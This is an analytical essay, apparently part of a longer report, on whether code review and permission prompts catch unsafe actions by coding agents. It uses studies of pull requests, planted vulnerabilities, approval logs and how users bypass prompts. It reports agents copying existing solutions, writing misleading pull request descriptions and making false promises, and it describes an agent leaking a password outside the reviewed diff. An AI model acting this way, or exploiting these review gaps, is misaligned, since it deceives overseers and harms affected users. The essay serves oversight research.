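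When METR showed maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, they approved only 68 percent. After adjusting for this, METR concluded that roughly half of the AI pull requests that passed the tests would not be merged. On these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50 percent time horizon of about 50 minutes by the grader's standard, but only about 8 minutes by the maintainers'. METR regards the exact horizons as unstable, but the large gap is robust.

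These models are old, and each had a single attempt with no feedback, so current agents may have a much lower rejection rate. The studies are still good evidence that commercial review does more than confirm that the work is finished, because the reviewers noticed code that would be hard to maintain, code that broke something else, and fixes that passed the tests without solving the problem.

But hardly any of these reasons concern safety. The maintainers' form offered three reasons for rejection: failure of the core function, damage to other code and poor code quality. Damage to other code is the closest to a side effect, and reviewers can see it because it happens inside the project. The form had no category for a security hole, a leaked credential or an unauthorized action. The maintainers could also write comments, so they may still have reported such problems, but METR wasn't measuring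 whether they noticed them.

METR also removed stray debugging files from the agents' work before most of the reviews, because nobody had told the agents to clean up. That was fair for a study of code quality, but it meant the maintainers could not object to one of the few side effects that would have appeared in the pull requests.

The earlier study included some misconduct that the pull requests might never have revealed. In several runs, the agent found the human developer's finished solution on GitHub. METR discarded those runs, then checked the other runs on the same tasks by hand and found a few more cases. A copied solution can make an excellent pull request, so a customer who reads only the code is unlikely to notice the copying.

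### Planted vulnerabilities

Since METR didn't test whether reviewers recognize dangerous code, the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted some. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, mostly software developers, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' vacations. The researchers did not mention security. Every version of the change contained one ordinary bug and one of two vulnerabilities.

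The first vulnerability was SQL injection, where a program puts a user's input directly into a database query, so an attacker can enter text that the database runs as part of the command. The second was a missing check on a number, which let users benefit by entering a negative amount. After the first review, Braz and colleagues warned the participants that the code contained a vulnerability and let them look again.

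| Planted problem | Reviewers who saw it | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 |
| Unchecked number | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 |
| Ordinary bug | 146 | 76 (52%) | 0 | 70 |

This is some of the best evidence that commercial review and safety oversight overlap. Without prompting, reviewers found SQL injection, a famous vulnerability, more often than they found the ordinary bug. This seems to require that they already know the danger. SQL injection is widely taught, and the reviewers who caught it often said it was common and easy to notice. The unchecked number had the same root cause and a similar fix, but reviewers had no well-known attack to associate with it.

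In this experiment, finding the bug did not significantly predict finding the vulnerability once Braz and colleagues had controlled for other factors, so a company's best bug-finders may not be its best safety reviewers. Reviewers were more likely to find the vulnerability if they reviewed code often, and if they usually thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code.

Many reviewers who found the vulnerability only after the warning said they had been checking for correctness the first time. This suggests that asking reviewers to focus on security could help, which *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested on 150 reviewers. The researchers told all of them that the code compiled and passed its tests, much as a customer sees a green check mark beside an agent's pull request. Reviewers who were also asked to focus on security were eight times as likely to detect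 the vulnerabilities as those given no further instructions. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when it was tailored to the planted vulnerabilities.

So a single sentence of instruction can turn an ordinary code review into a much better security review, but such an instruction may not be enough when people are also producing the code. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed security-related programming tasks with and without the AI assistant GitHub Copilot. They knew that the researchers would evaluate security, but only a few explicitly considered it while using Copilot. None produced a fully secure program with or without Copilot, and many didn't realize that their final code was insecure.

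Believing that an AI wrote the code doesn't seem to make reviewers read it more thoroughly. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as written by an AI tool. Reviewers looked at the labelled passages longer, up to 60 percent longer when the code was complex, but their eye movements showed no sign of closer inspection. The researchers planted faults in the code but did not score whether anyone found them, so it is unknown whether the extra time was useful.

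All the planted flaws were in code on the reviewer's screen. These experiments therefore measure only whether people recognize a danger they can see, which is one of the four conditions for safety oversight. Reviewers saw no action records, so they could not have noticed, for example, that an agent had copied a password to a shared server.

### Why people miss rare problems

Participants in the planted-vulnerability experiments always had something to find. A reviewer at work may read hundreds of pull requests without seeing a leaked credential, and research on visual search suggests that this makes the reviewer worse at spotting one. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, which reports these figures,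 lists later experiments that found the same low-prevalence effect with road hazards, baggage scans and mammograms.

One explanation is that people demand more evidence before reporting something they rarely see. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyze the effect as a shift of this kind. Signal detection theory gives a simple model of it. Suppose that every item produces some level of suspicion in the observer. For harmless items the levels follow a bell curve centered on 0, and for targets they follow one centered on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The observer reports a target whenever suspicion exceeds a threshold c. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, then:

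misses = Φ(c − 3)

false alarms = 1 − Φ(c)

With the threshold halfway, at 1.5, the observer misses 6.7 percent of targets and raises false alarms on 6.7 percent of harmless items. (The distance of 3 was chosen to match the 7 percent that Wolfe and colleagues measured.) Raising the threshold to 2.48 increases misses to 30 percent but cuts false alarms to 0.7 percent. The observer can still tell targets from harmless items as well as before, but now needs stronger evidence to report a target.

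That reluctance can even be sensible. If a fraction q of items are targets and both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold that gives the fewest errors is:

c = 1.5 + ln((1 − q) / q) / 3

When only 1 percent of items contain targets (q), the ideal observer sets the threshold c at 3.03 and misses about half of the targets. When people review agents' work, the two errors are not equally bad. A false alarm delays the reviewer's own work, whereas a missed leak may hurt only strangers. A reviewer who considers only the personal consequences will set the threshold even higher.

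Inattention is another explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 percent of trials. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, shorter sessions are more likely to help reviewers than better incentives.

Reading commands differs from searching images, but the low-prevalence effect would help explain the gap between the two permission experiments. Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command in a session that could run past 50 prompts, and they stopped 14 percent of these commands. In Yan's experiment, 7 of 18 actions were overreach, and participants who saw all 18 blocked 60 percent of the overreach. The effect also fits the testers' decline during long sessions, since each harmless prompt gave them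 more reason to expect another. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because participants who saw only the actions a model had escalated blocked slightly less of the overreach than those who saw all 18, even though it made up 7 of their 10 prompts.

The effect matters for commercial review because misbehavior is rarer than defects. If one fix in seven is wrong, a reviewer who reads 20 a week will see about three bad ones and stay in practice. The same reviewer will see only about one credential leak a year if one fix in 1,000 contains one. A good record of catching bugs then gives little assurance about catching leaks, even when both are in the code. As agents improve, defects also become rare and reviewers may start to miss more of them, which would make review stop paying for itself sooner.

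The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second person searching alongside the first. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one improved the detection of rare targets. In that remedy, people did short bursts of searching in which targets were common and were told whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms. A second reviewer or a forced pause before each approval may therefore help less than a company expects.

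*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes a related idea, planting known targets among the real items. For agents, a company could occasionally put a fake dangerous command in a permission prompt, or a harmless fake credential in a pull request, and tell reviewers afterwards whether they had caught it. Reviewers would then see such problems more often and get feedback on them. The company would also learn how often its developers catch these problems in their own code, which Anthropic's experiment could not measure.

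## Records and surveys of code review

In the experiments with planted flaws, the material reviewers saw always contained the flaw. At work, reviewers see only what a pull request contains, which may not include the problem, and many agent pull requests have no recorded reviewer. Public code repositories record review decisions, and several surveys have asked reviewers how they make them.

### What a pull request shows and leaves out

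The main part of a pull request is the diff, which lists every line the agent added to or removed from the project's files. The pull request also includes a description of the change, usually written by the agent, and the results of automatic tests, which often run on a separate, clean machine. Reviewers can comment on particular lines, and the author can reply.

Software makes the diff by comparing two versions of the project's files, so it contains nothing about how the agent got from one version to the other. Commands the agent ran, data it read and systems it connected to leave no trace there unless they changed one of those files. For the billing job, this leaves out most of what a safety reviewer would want to know:

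| What the agent did | What the pull request shows |
|---|---|
| Corrected the function | The eleven changed lines |
| Wrote a test | The code of the test |
| Ran the test on realistic invoices | At most, that the test passed |
| Read the developer's configuration file | Nothing |
| Copied the password to the shared server | Nothing |
| Connected to the billing database | Nothing |

An alert reviewer could still infer some of what the agent did outside the pull request. For example, a test that needs realistic invoices needs a database, and the reviewer could ask in a comment how the agent got access to it. Comments are therefore the only part of a pull request that can reveal what happened elsewhere, provided somebody asks and the agent answers truthfully.

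### How many agent pull requests a person reviews

Much of the research uses AIDev, a dataset of more than 930,000 pull requests that coding agents opened on the code-hosting site GitHub. Researchers usually study the 33,596 from repositories that at least 100 users have starred, or bookmarked. Those pull requests date from late 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, so the agents are more than a year old.

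Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted who had reviewed them. They also compared agent and human pull requests in repositories that had both:

| | All agent pull requests (33,596) | Agent, shared repositories (9,616) | Human, shared repositories (5,574) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI reviewers | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
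| At least one human reviewer | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

84 percent of agent pull requests show no sign of a human reviewer. But in the shared repositories, people were about as likely to take part in reviewing an agent's work as a person's. The high overall figure seems to depend more on where agents do most of their work than on how people treat that work.

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that 22 of the 2,807 repositories in the same dataset accounted for half of the agents' pull requests, and one repository for 8,913 of them. A few developers who merge everything their agents produce can therefore change the average a lot. Excluding security-related changes, the median pull request closed in about seven minutes, and the median one from OpenAI's Codex in just over one minute. Hardly anyone could review a substantial change in that time, although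 the developer who ran the agent may have read the code before opening the pull request.

The records can undercount or overcount review. Duma and colleagues had to count a pull request as unreviewed if a maintainer read it carefully and merged it without comment, while a person who wrote only "thanks" counts as having taken part.

More recent data show much more human review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) follows a different collection of public pull requests over time. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14 percent, roughly the same as for human pull requests, whose rate had stayed steady.

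That result depends on whether the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer or as the author. Agarwal and colleagues found that independent review is more common for agent code than for human code if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less common otherwise. The developer was the only person who examined the work in 40.1 percent of agent pull requests, and the comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5 percent.

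A check by the developer who ordered the work clearly counts as commercial review, since that developer is in effect the customer. Its value as safety oversight is less clear. The developer wants the fix merged and may not look for reasons to delay it, but is also the person most likely to have watched the agent work and to have the record of its actions.

Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more agent code and commented less over time. They treat this finding and the rise in the number of reviewed pull requests as a disagreement about whether oversight is growing or eroding, but the number of reviews could rise while the quality of each review falls.

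All these records come from public projects, where many reviewers are volunteers. The records can't show how often companies review agents' work in private code, where most commercial review presumably happens.

### What reviewers comment on

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI code needs 11.8 percent more rounds of review, a finding several later papers repeat. The researchers collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. Each conversation is a thread of comments on one block of changed code.

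The comparison uses less than half of these conversations. People started 116,874 about human code and 6,519 about agent code, and AI reviewers started the rest. Conversations about human code contained 1.76 comments on average. An increase of 11.8 percent brings that to about 1.97, or about one extra comment for every five conversations.

The count also includes the agent's own replies. When people reviewed agent code, two thirds of the conversations continued after the reviewer's first message, typically because the agent replied. The count is therefore weak evidence that reviewers read agent code more closely, or even that they wrote more about it.

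In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request, and the agent said it would. When the reviewer asked where the new pull request was, the agent replied that it couldn't create one. Review caught the false statement only because the reviewer followed up on the agent's promise.

Zhong and colleagues used a language model to sort the first comment of each conversation into nine types, and its labels agreed closely with a researcher's on a sample of 383. About half of the comments written by humans suggested improvements, such as to clarity, style or structure. Requests for clarification made up 31 percent of comments on human code and 17 percent on agent code. In a second classification in the same paper, the categories that include a question add up to about 43 percent of first comments on human code and 23 percent on agent code.

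This drop in questions matters more for safety oversight than the number of rounds, because a reviewer who asks questions might discover what an agent did outside the diff. One reviewer in the dataset asked why a change removed a mock credential from a test setup. A similar question about the billing test could have exposed the copied password. Reviewers may ask agents fewer questions because they don't expect a useful explanation, or because it is quicker to tell an agent what to do. Duma and colleagues found that about 26 percent of human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2 percent of those on human pull requests in the same repositories.

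None of the nine types is about an agent's conduct. The closest, "external impact", covers consequences for the wider system. A reviewer's question about why an agent had access to customer data would probably count as a request for clarification, so the study can't show how often reviewers raise such concerns.

Reviewers do raise security when they comment on agents' code. Haider and Zimmermann analyzed 19,450 comments on 3,177 agent pull requests and identified 12 recurring themes. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* that reviewers frequently raised documentation, restructuring, style, testing and security, as well as whether the code worked. But comments show only what reviewers noticed. To measure what reviewers missed, researchers have to know what was wrong with the code, so experiments with planted flaws are still needed.

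### How security-related changes fare

If reviewers are alert to danger, they should treat sensitive changes differently. To test this, Siddiq and colleagues searched the 33,596 agent pull requests for words such as "password" and "vulnerability". They read the 2,598 matches and kept the 1,293 whose main purpose was to improve security, for example by fixing a vulnerability or adding a login check.

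Developers had merged 61.5 percent of the security-related agent pull requests that had closed, compared with 77.3 percent of other agent pull requests. The median time to close was 3.92 hours for security-related pull requests and 0.11 hours for the others. Security-related pull requests also received more comments, an average of 2.5 compared with 1.0.

This looks like careful review, but security-related changes also tend to be much larger. Once Siddiq and colleagues grouped pull requests by the length of their descriptions, most of the gap in merge rates disappeared:

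| Length of description | Security-related, merged | Other, merged |
|---|---|---|
| Under 36 words | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| Over 69 words | 53.4% | 60.2% |
| All | 61.5% | 77.3% |

Three quarters of the security-related pull requests were in the group with the longest descriptions. If the other pull requests had the same mix of description lengths, developers would have merged about 66 percent of them, and the gap in merge rates would be under 5 percentage points instead of nearly 16. Description length is a rough measure of a change's size, so differences in size may also explain part of the remaining gap.

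Developers still seem to apply some extra caution. Among pull requests with long descriptions, security-related ones took a median of 16.5 hours to close, compared with 5.7 hours for others. Developers also merged a smaller share of agents' security changes than of people's. In repositories where agents had made such changes, developers merged 79.2 percent of 634 human security changes, though these may have been smaller or better than the agents' changes.

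But the extra caution applies to changes that are described as security work. The study did not look for agent pull requests that made a program less secure, and a rejection doesn't mean anyone found a vulnerability. A fix for double charges would not be in the security group, even if its diff contained a leaked password. These records therefore show that people slow down when they know a change is sensitive, but not whether they notice when a change that seems ordinary is dangerous.

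### Descriptions that do not match the code

False reporting is a form of misbehavior that should be relatively easy to catch when it concerns the code, since the claim and the evidence are on the same page. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for it in 23,247 closed pull requests from the AIDev dataset. They gave each one a consistency score from 0 to 1:

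score = 0.3 · scope + 0.4 · files + 0.3 · task

The scope term measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code. The files term measures whether the kinds of files the description mentions changed, so a description that mentions new tests scores badly if no test file changed. The task term measures whether the wording fits the type of job, such as a bug fix. Gong and colleagues flagged every pull request with a score below 0.61 as seriously inconsistent.

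They flagged 406, or 1.7 percent. The true rate could well be different, because the score is crude. When two of the researchers checked 600 pull requests by hand, 74 percent of the flagged ones were misaligned, but the score had flagged only 55 percent of the misaligned ones. The flagged rate ranged from 0.4 percent for Devin to 8.7 percent for GitHub Copilot.

In a classification of 432 pull requests that were at least partly misaligned, 45.4 percent had descriptions that claimed changes the agent hadn't made. Another 22 percent had descriptions that left out significant changes, which is closer to hiding a side effect. A further 18.8 percent had generic or unfinished text.

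Developers merged 28.3 percent of the flagged pull requests and 80 percent of the rest. More than half of the flagged pull requests came from Copilot, and developers merged only 8 of those 234. Most of Copilot's mismatches were descriptions of changes that the code didn't contain. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases announcing that work is about to start, so many of these cases may have been unfinished jobs, not finished work with a false description. The low merge rate may therefore partly reflect reviewers closing empty pull requests without detecting a false report.

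The other four agents are probably a better test. Their acceptance rates imply that developers merged 107 of 172 flagged pull requests, or 62 percent, compared with about 82 percent of unflagged ones. If the flags were right, developers still merged most of the inconsistent work, though they may have corrected some descriptions or decided the code was good anyway.

The best-known result is that flagged pull requests took 3.5 times as long to merge, an average of 55.8 hours instead of 16.0. But this figure is based on only 115 cases, and a few of them seem to raise it considerably. The paper's breakdown by agent includes 112 of the 115, which average about 34 hours. For the overall average to be 55.8 hours, the other three must have averaged about five weeks. Unflagged pull requests in the same breakdown average about 13 hours, so the ratio is closer to 2.7.

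The delay is poor evidence that reviewers caught anything, since it was measured only for pull requests that they eventually merged. Flagged pull requests also received fewer reviews on average (0.42 versus 0.74) and fewer comments (0.37 versus 0.64), though one would expect more discussion if reviewers had spent the extra time questioning the descriptions. These averages include rejected pull requests, and some checking leaves no record, but a simple explanation for the delay is that the pull requests spent longer waiting.

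So review probably stops some false reporting, mainly where the promised code is plainly missing. The longer merge times mostly show that review is slower. Both results are also limited to claims checkable against the diff. An agent could falsely say that it had tested a fix on real invoices without lowering its score. In the billing job, the agent's summary described the fix accurately but left out the password, so this method would have found nothing wrong.

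### What practitioners say about reviewing agents' work

Repository records show decisions but rarely the reasons for them. To find the reasons, Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads and took a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026 that discussed code review. Language models labelled the claims in each document and attached a quotation to every label. The researchers then used the labels to build a causal model by hand. It has 26 factors and 67 links.

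Many of the links involve how deeply people review. Agents produce more code than reviewers have time for, so reviewers skim, and after a while they also lose motivation. Clean, professional-looking code makes this worse because reviewers are less wary of it. Skepticism about AI makes reviewers slower but more thorough. Agents' code also often lacks a clear rationale, so a reviewer has to work out what it was meant to do before judging whether it does it.

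Shallow review can make later review worse, because reviewers who skim learn less about the code and get less practice at finding subtle faults. Like the low-prevalence effect, this could make review stop paying for itself sooner.

This is a theory of what practitioners believe, and Agarwal and colleagues don't claim to have tested it. People who post about code review are not typical developers, some of them sell review tools, and AI may have written some of the posts. The theory is most useful for explaining why studies of the same repositories disagree. For example, a quick merge could mean that a skilled reviewer saw a simple change, or that a tired one approved it without reading it.

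A survey can at least ask reviewers which it was. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, published in October 2026, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about human and AI-written pull requests. Nearly half had reviewed more than 40 AI-written ones. About 65 percent said they initially trusted AI-written code less, and 61 percent said they required more evidence before approving it. Their answers to more specific questions also differed:

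| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Blocks a change if part of it can't be verified in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves such a change and notes the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Pauses the review if it is unclear who owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

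If many reviewers really don't accept a passing test as proof, commercial review should be fairly good at catching faked tests. Survey respondents were also more likely to run or inspect the tests themselves for AI-written code (65 percent) than for human code (52 percent).

There is much less evidence that reviewers look for harm outside the code. Rahman and colleagues asked what makes AI-written work harder to approve. Of the 158 people who gave reasons, 64 said that AI misses the project's context, which was the most common answer. Only 15 mentioned security, safety or compliance, a category that includes exposed credentials. Respondents could also choose what they would like to receive with a pull request, with options that included a statement of purpose, smaller changes, a summary of which parts AI had written, and a promise that someone could maintain the code. A record of the agent's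 actions was not an option, so even this detailed survey treated review as a judgment about the deliverable.

Respondents may also review code less strictly than they reported. The survey always asked about human code before AI code, on the same page, which may have encouraged people to give different answers for the two. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code changes. Labelling a change as AI-written had no clear effect on their decisions, and they accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. The eye-tracking study of AI labels also found no sign that the labels led to closer inspection.

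### Who does the reviewing

The same research team's *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also appeared in October 2026 and reports on 239 practitioners from 31 countries. The two papers probably draw on the same respondents, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other. Rahman and colleagues found that reviewers don't reject AI-written pull requests on principle. They will spend time on one that is limited in scope, comes with reasons that fit the project, and has had more validation than the automatic tests. They also want a contributor who answers questions and someone who will be responsible for the code after the merge.

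When these are missing, the reviewer has to do the work the contributor skipped, which the paper calls "reviewability debt". In an open-source project, a contributor using an agent can produce a change in minutes that takes a volunteer an hour to check. The volunteer does the review but gets only part of the benefit, so postponing or closing the pull request is often sensible. A company that uses agents on its own code pays for both the agent and the reviewer, so it has more reason to review, but only for harms it would bear itself.

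Some projects have responded by holding a person responsible for what an agent submits. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of these policies, 74 percent required human involvement and 51 percent required contributors to disclose AI use. A contributor who is responsible for the code has more reason to check it carefully, and perhaps also to ask what the agent did while writing it.

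In LeadDev's survey of 377 engineers and leaders, 47 percent said that AI agents review code that the same agents wrote, and only 14 percent reported clear standards for review. The survey's sponsor sells code review products and benefits if companies believe their review is inadequate, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

AI agents do review their own code in public repositories, though this doesn't show how common the practice is inside companies. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an AI agent was the first to comment on agent-written code, and in 94 percent of them the same agent had written the code. An agent that missed a mistake while writing the code may well miss it again in review. If it sees only the diff, it also has no more access to the action record than a human reviewer would.

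The lack of clear standards may be easier to fix. A written standard could require every reviewer to focus on security, an instruction that worked well in the experiment by Braz and colleagues. It could also require the reviewer to check which systems the agent had used.

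## Approval and interruption logs from coding agents

Repository records start when an agent opens its pull request, so they leave out what people do while it is still working. Companies that run coding agents can log this activity, including each time a user approves a permission prompt, rejects a plan or stops the agent partway through. Most of these users are working on their own projects, so unlike the testers in Anthropic's experiment, they bear the consequences of the agent's mistakes.

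### Why users approve commands but reject plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of its plans. They are 13 times as likely to reject a plan as to reject a single action.

One interpretation is that people scrutinize an agent's plan because it determines whether they get the fix they want. They may approve commands quickly, even though commands determine the side effects, because a command usually affects only how the agent reaches the fix. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar pattern in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. In the billing job, a user with these habits might have spent ten minutes discussing whether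 to correct the function or rewrite it, and one second approving the command that copied the password.

The two percentages don't establish that people behave this way, though if they do, commercial review and safety oversight diverge before there is a deliverable to read. Most prompts are for harmless commands, which users should approve. Plans often need changing, and a user may reject one only because reading it reminded them of a requirement they forgot to mention. Even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly every prompt and reject many plans.

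Dangerous commands do seem to be rare. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the company's safety classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 actions from employees' sessions, and Anthropic counts those blocks as false alarms. If one prompt in 200 were dangerous, a user who refused exactly the dangerous ones would approve 99.5 percent. Real users refuse six times as many, which could include all of the dangerous commands or none of them, so the approval rate doesn't show what share of dangerous commands they catch. Only an experiment with planted commands, like the one in which testers refused 13.6 percent, can help estimate that share.

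Users may also reject more plans because they can understand them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how agents present their requests and finds that plans and previews of file changes give people the most information. Most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyzes 290 reports of file damage and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear, with a few reports involving both. Clearer prompts should help with the second problem, though participants in Yan's experiment approved a lot of overreach that the prompts had described accurately.

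Practitioners' self-reports give some support to the more charitable interpretation. Of the 107 people whom Salerno and colleagues asked about permission requests, 47.7 percent said they read them carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. But 76.6 percent said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so how carefully they review depends on the danger as well as the task. A third also said they had become less careful over time.

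Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern. Developers were least likely to let agents read passwords and other sensitive files without close review, but 21 percent still did so often. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents.

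Of Wu and colleagues' respondents, 65 percent said they interrupt an agent because it has misunderstood the task, and 34 percent because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Misunderstandings are probably much more common than destructive commands, so these figures don't prove that users' attention is misplaced either. The difference between 97 and 39 percent may be mostly due to harmless prompts and imperfect plans. The prompts are still a weak safeguard, because the testers missed most of the harmful commands.

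### Users who turn the prompts off

According to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026. Such a rule approves a whole class of commands in advance, so users no longer see a prompt for each one. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

These rules are often much broader than they look. Five percent of users have a rule that allows any shell command, and another 43 percent have one that allows any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs any program it is given, so a rule that approves every Python command also approves a program that deletes a folder or uploads a file. The agent with the billing bug could have copied the password that way without an approval prompt. Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether the percentages are of all users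 or only of those with rules, so somewhere between a quarter and a half of all users have in effect approved everything.

Others switch off permission checks instead of using allow-rules. Sixty-two percent of users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at least once, and 25 percent of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. If users refused dangerous commands as often as the testers did, but only in the other 75 percent of sessions, they would stop about 10 percent of all dangerous commands. Allow-rules would lower that share further.

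The 97 percent approval rate is all the more surprising because users who write rules for routine commands should mainly see prompts for unusual ones, and the people who keep all their prompts are presumably more cautious. Both effects should lower the rate, yet it has risen from the 93 percent Anthropic reported earlier. Better models might explain the rise, since they propose fewer bad commands, and Anthropic may also have measured the two rates differently.

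Turning off the prompts can be reasonable. A developer may run the agent on an isolated machine that holds nothing valuable, and 82.2 percent of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues asked said they were more willing to grant permission in such an environment. Anthropic's figures don't show how many of the bypassed sessions were isolated. But Wu and colleagues tested 110 combinations and found none in which users who gave agents more freedom reported more safeguards, which suggests that users don't generally replace prompts with other protection. Only 20 percent of their respondents logged or audited agents' actions, so most of the others probably lost their last chance to notice a side effect outside the code when they skipped a prompt.

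### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions comes closest to testing manual approval on real projects. The model that graded the sessions for Anthropic classified 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automated checking as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. The rate was higher under manual approval at every level of severity, but the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

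The main problem is selection, because Anthropic doesn't report what share of all sessions it flagged in each mode. With invented numbers, automated checking could look safer among flagged sessions and be slightly more dangerous overall:

| | Manual approval | Automated checking |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |
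| Serious harm as a share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.072% |

The order reverses if the safety systems flag automated sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones. That could happen if they also flag attempts the classifier has already blocked, which would add many harmless sessions to the automated column. If they flag automated and manual sessions equally often, the advantage of automated checking is real for these two groups of sessions.

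It could still have other causes, because users chose their own mode. Developers may keep manual approval for production systems because an agent can do serious damage there. On the other hand, people may give longer jobs to an agent that doesn't keep stopping, which creates more opportunities for harm and would make automated checking look worse than it is. "Manual" sessions may also include commands that an allow-rule approved without asking anyone, so the 6.3 percent may partly measure the rules instead of people's judgment.

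The percentages are less certain because a model assigned the grades, and Anthropic's article doesn't report how well those grades agreed with human judgment. Severity is also hard to grade. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a different model sorted problems in coding sessions by how much damage they did. It matched the experts' agreed answer 64 percent of the time, and two experts working separately agreed only 71 percent of the time.

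Random grading errors would not create the gap, though. If Anthropic's grader wrongly found serious harm in 2 percent of harmless sessions in both modes, the true rates would be about 4.4 and 0.4 percent, an even larger ratio. Errors that differ between modes are more worrying. For example, a grader might count a user's approval of a command as a request for it, which would make manual approval look safer than it was.

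Despite these problems, we can at least conclude that having something to lose does not make manual approval reliable. Some people who were approving actions on their own projects still ended up with serious harm they hadn't asked for.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

If people are bad at approving every step, perhaps they should watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users move in this direction as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a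 question or is stopped by the user.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy rather than a loss of interest. It says effective oversight doesn't require approving every action, but "being in a position to intervene ...". This is a sensible goal, and approving each step is easy to improve on. But the interruption rate only measures how often people intervene, so it doesn't show whether they do so when it matters.

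The most common reasons for interrupting have little to do with danger. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions into groups, of which these were the largest:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
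| The requirements had changed | 5% |

These reasons add up to only 68 percent, so the remainder may include people stopping harmful actions. Still, the listed reasons look like supervision of the work rather than safety oversight. Some of the increase in interruptions may come from experienced users taking on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Automatic approval and interruptions both rise on average with experience, but the study doesn't show that the people who switched off approval are the ones watching more closely. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

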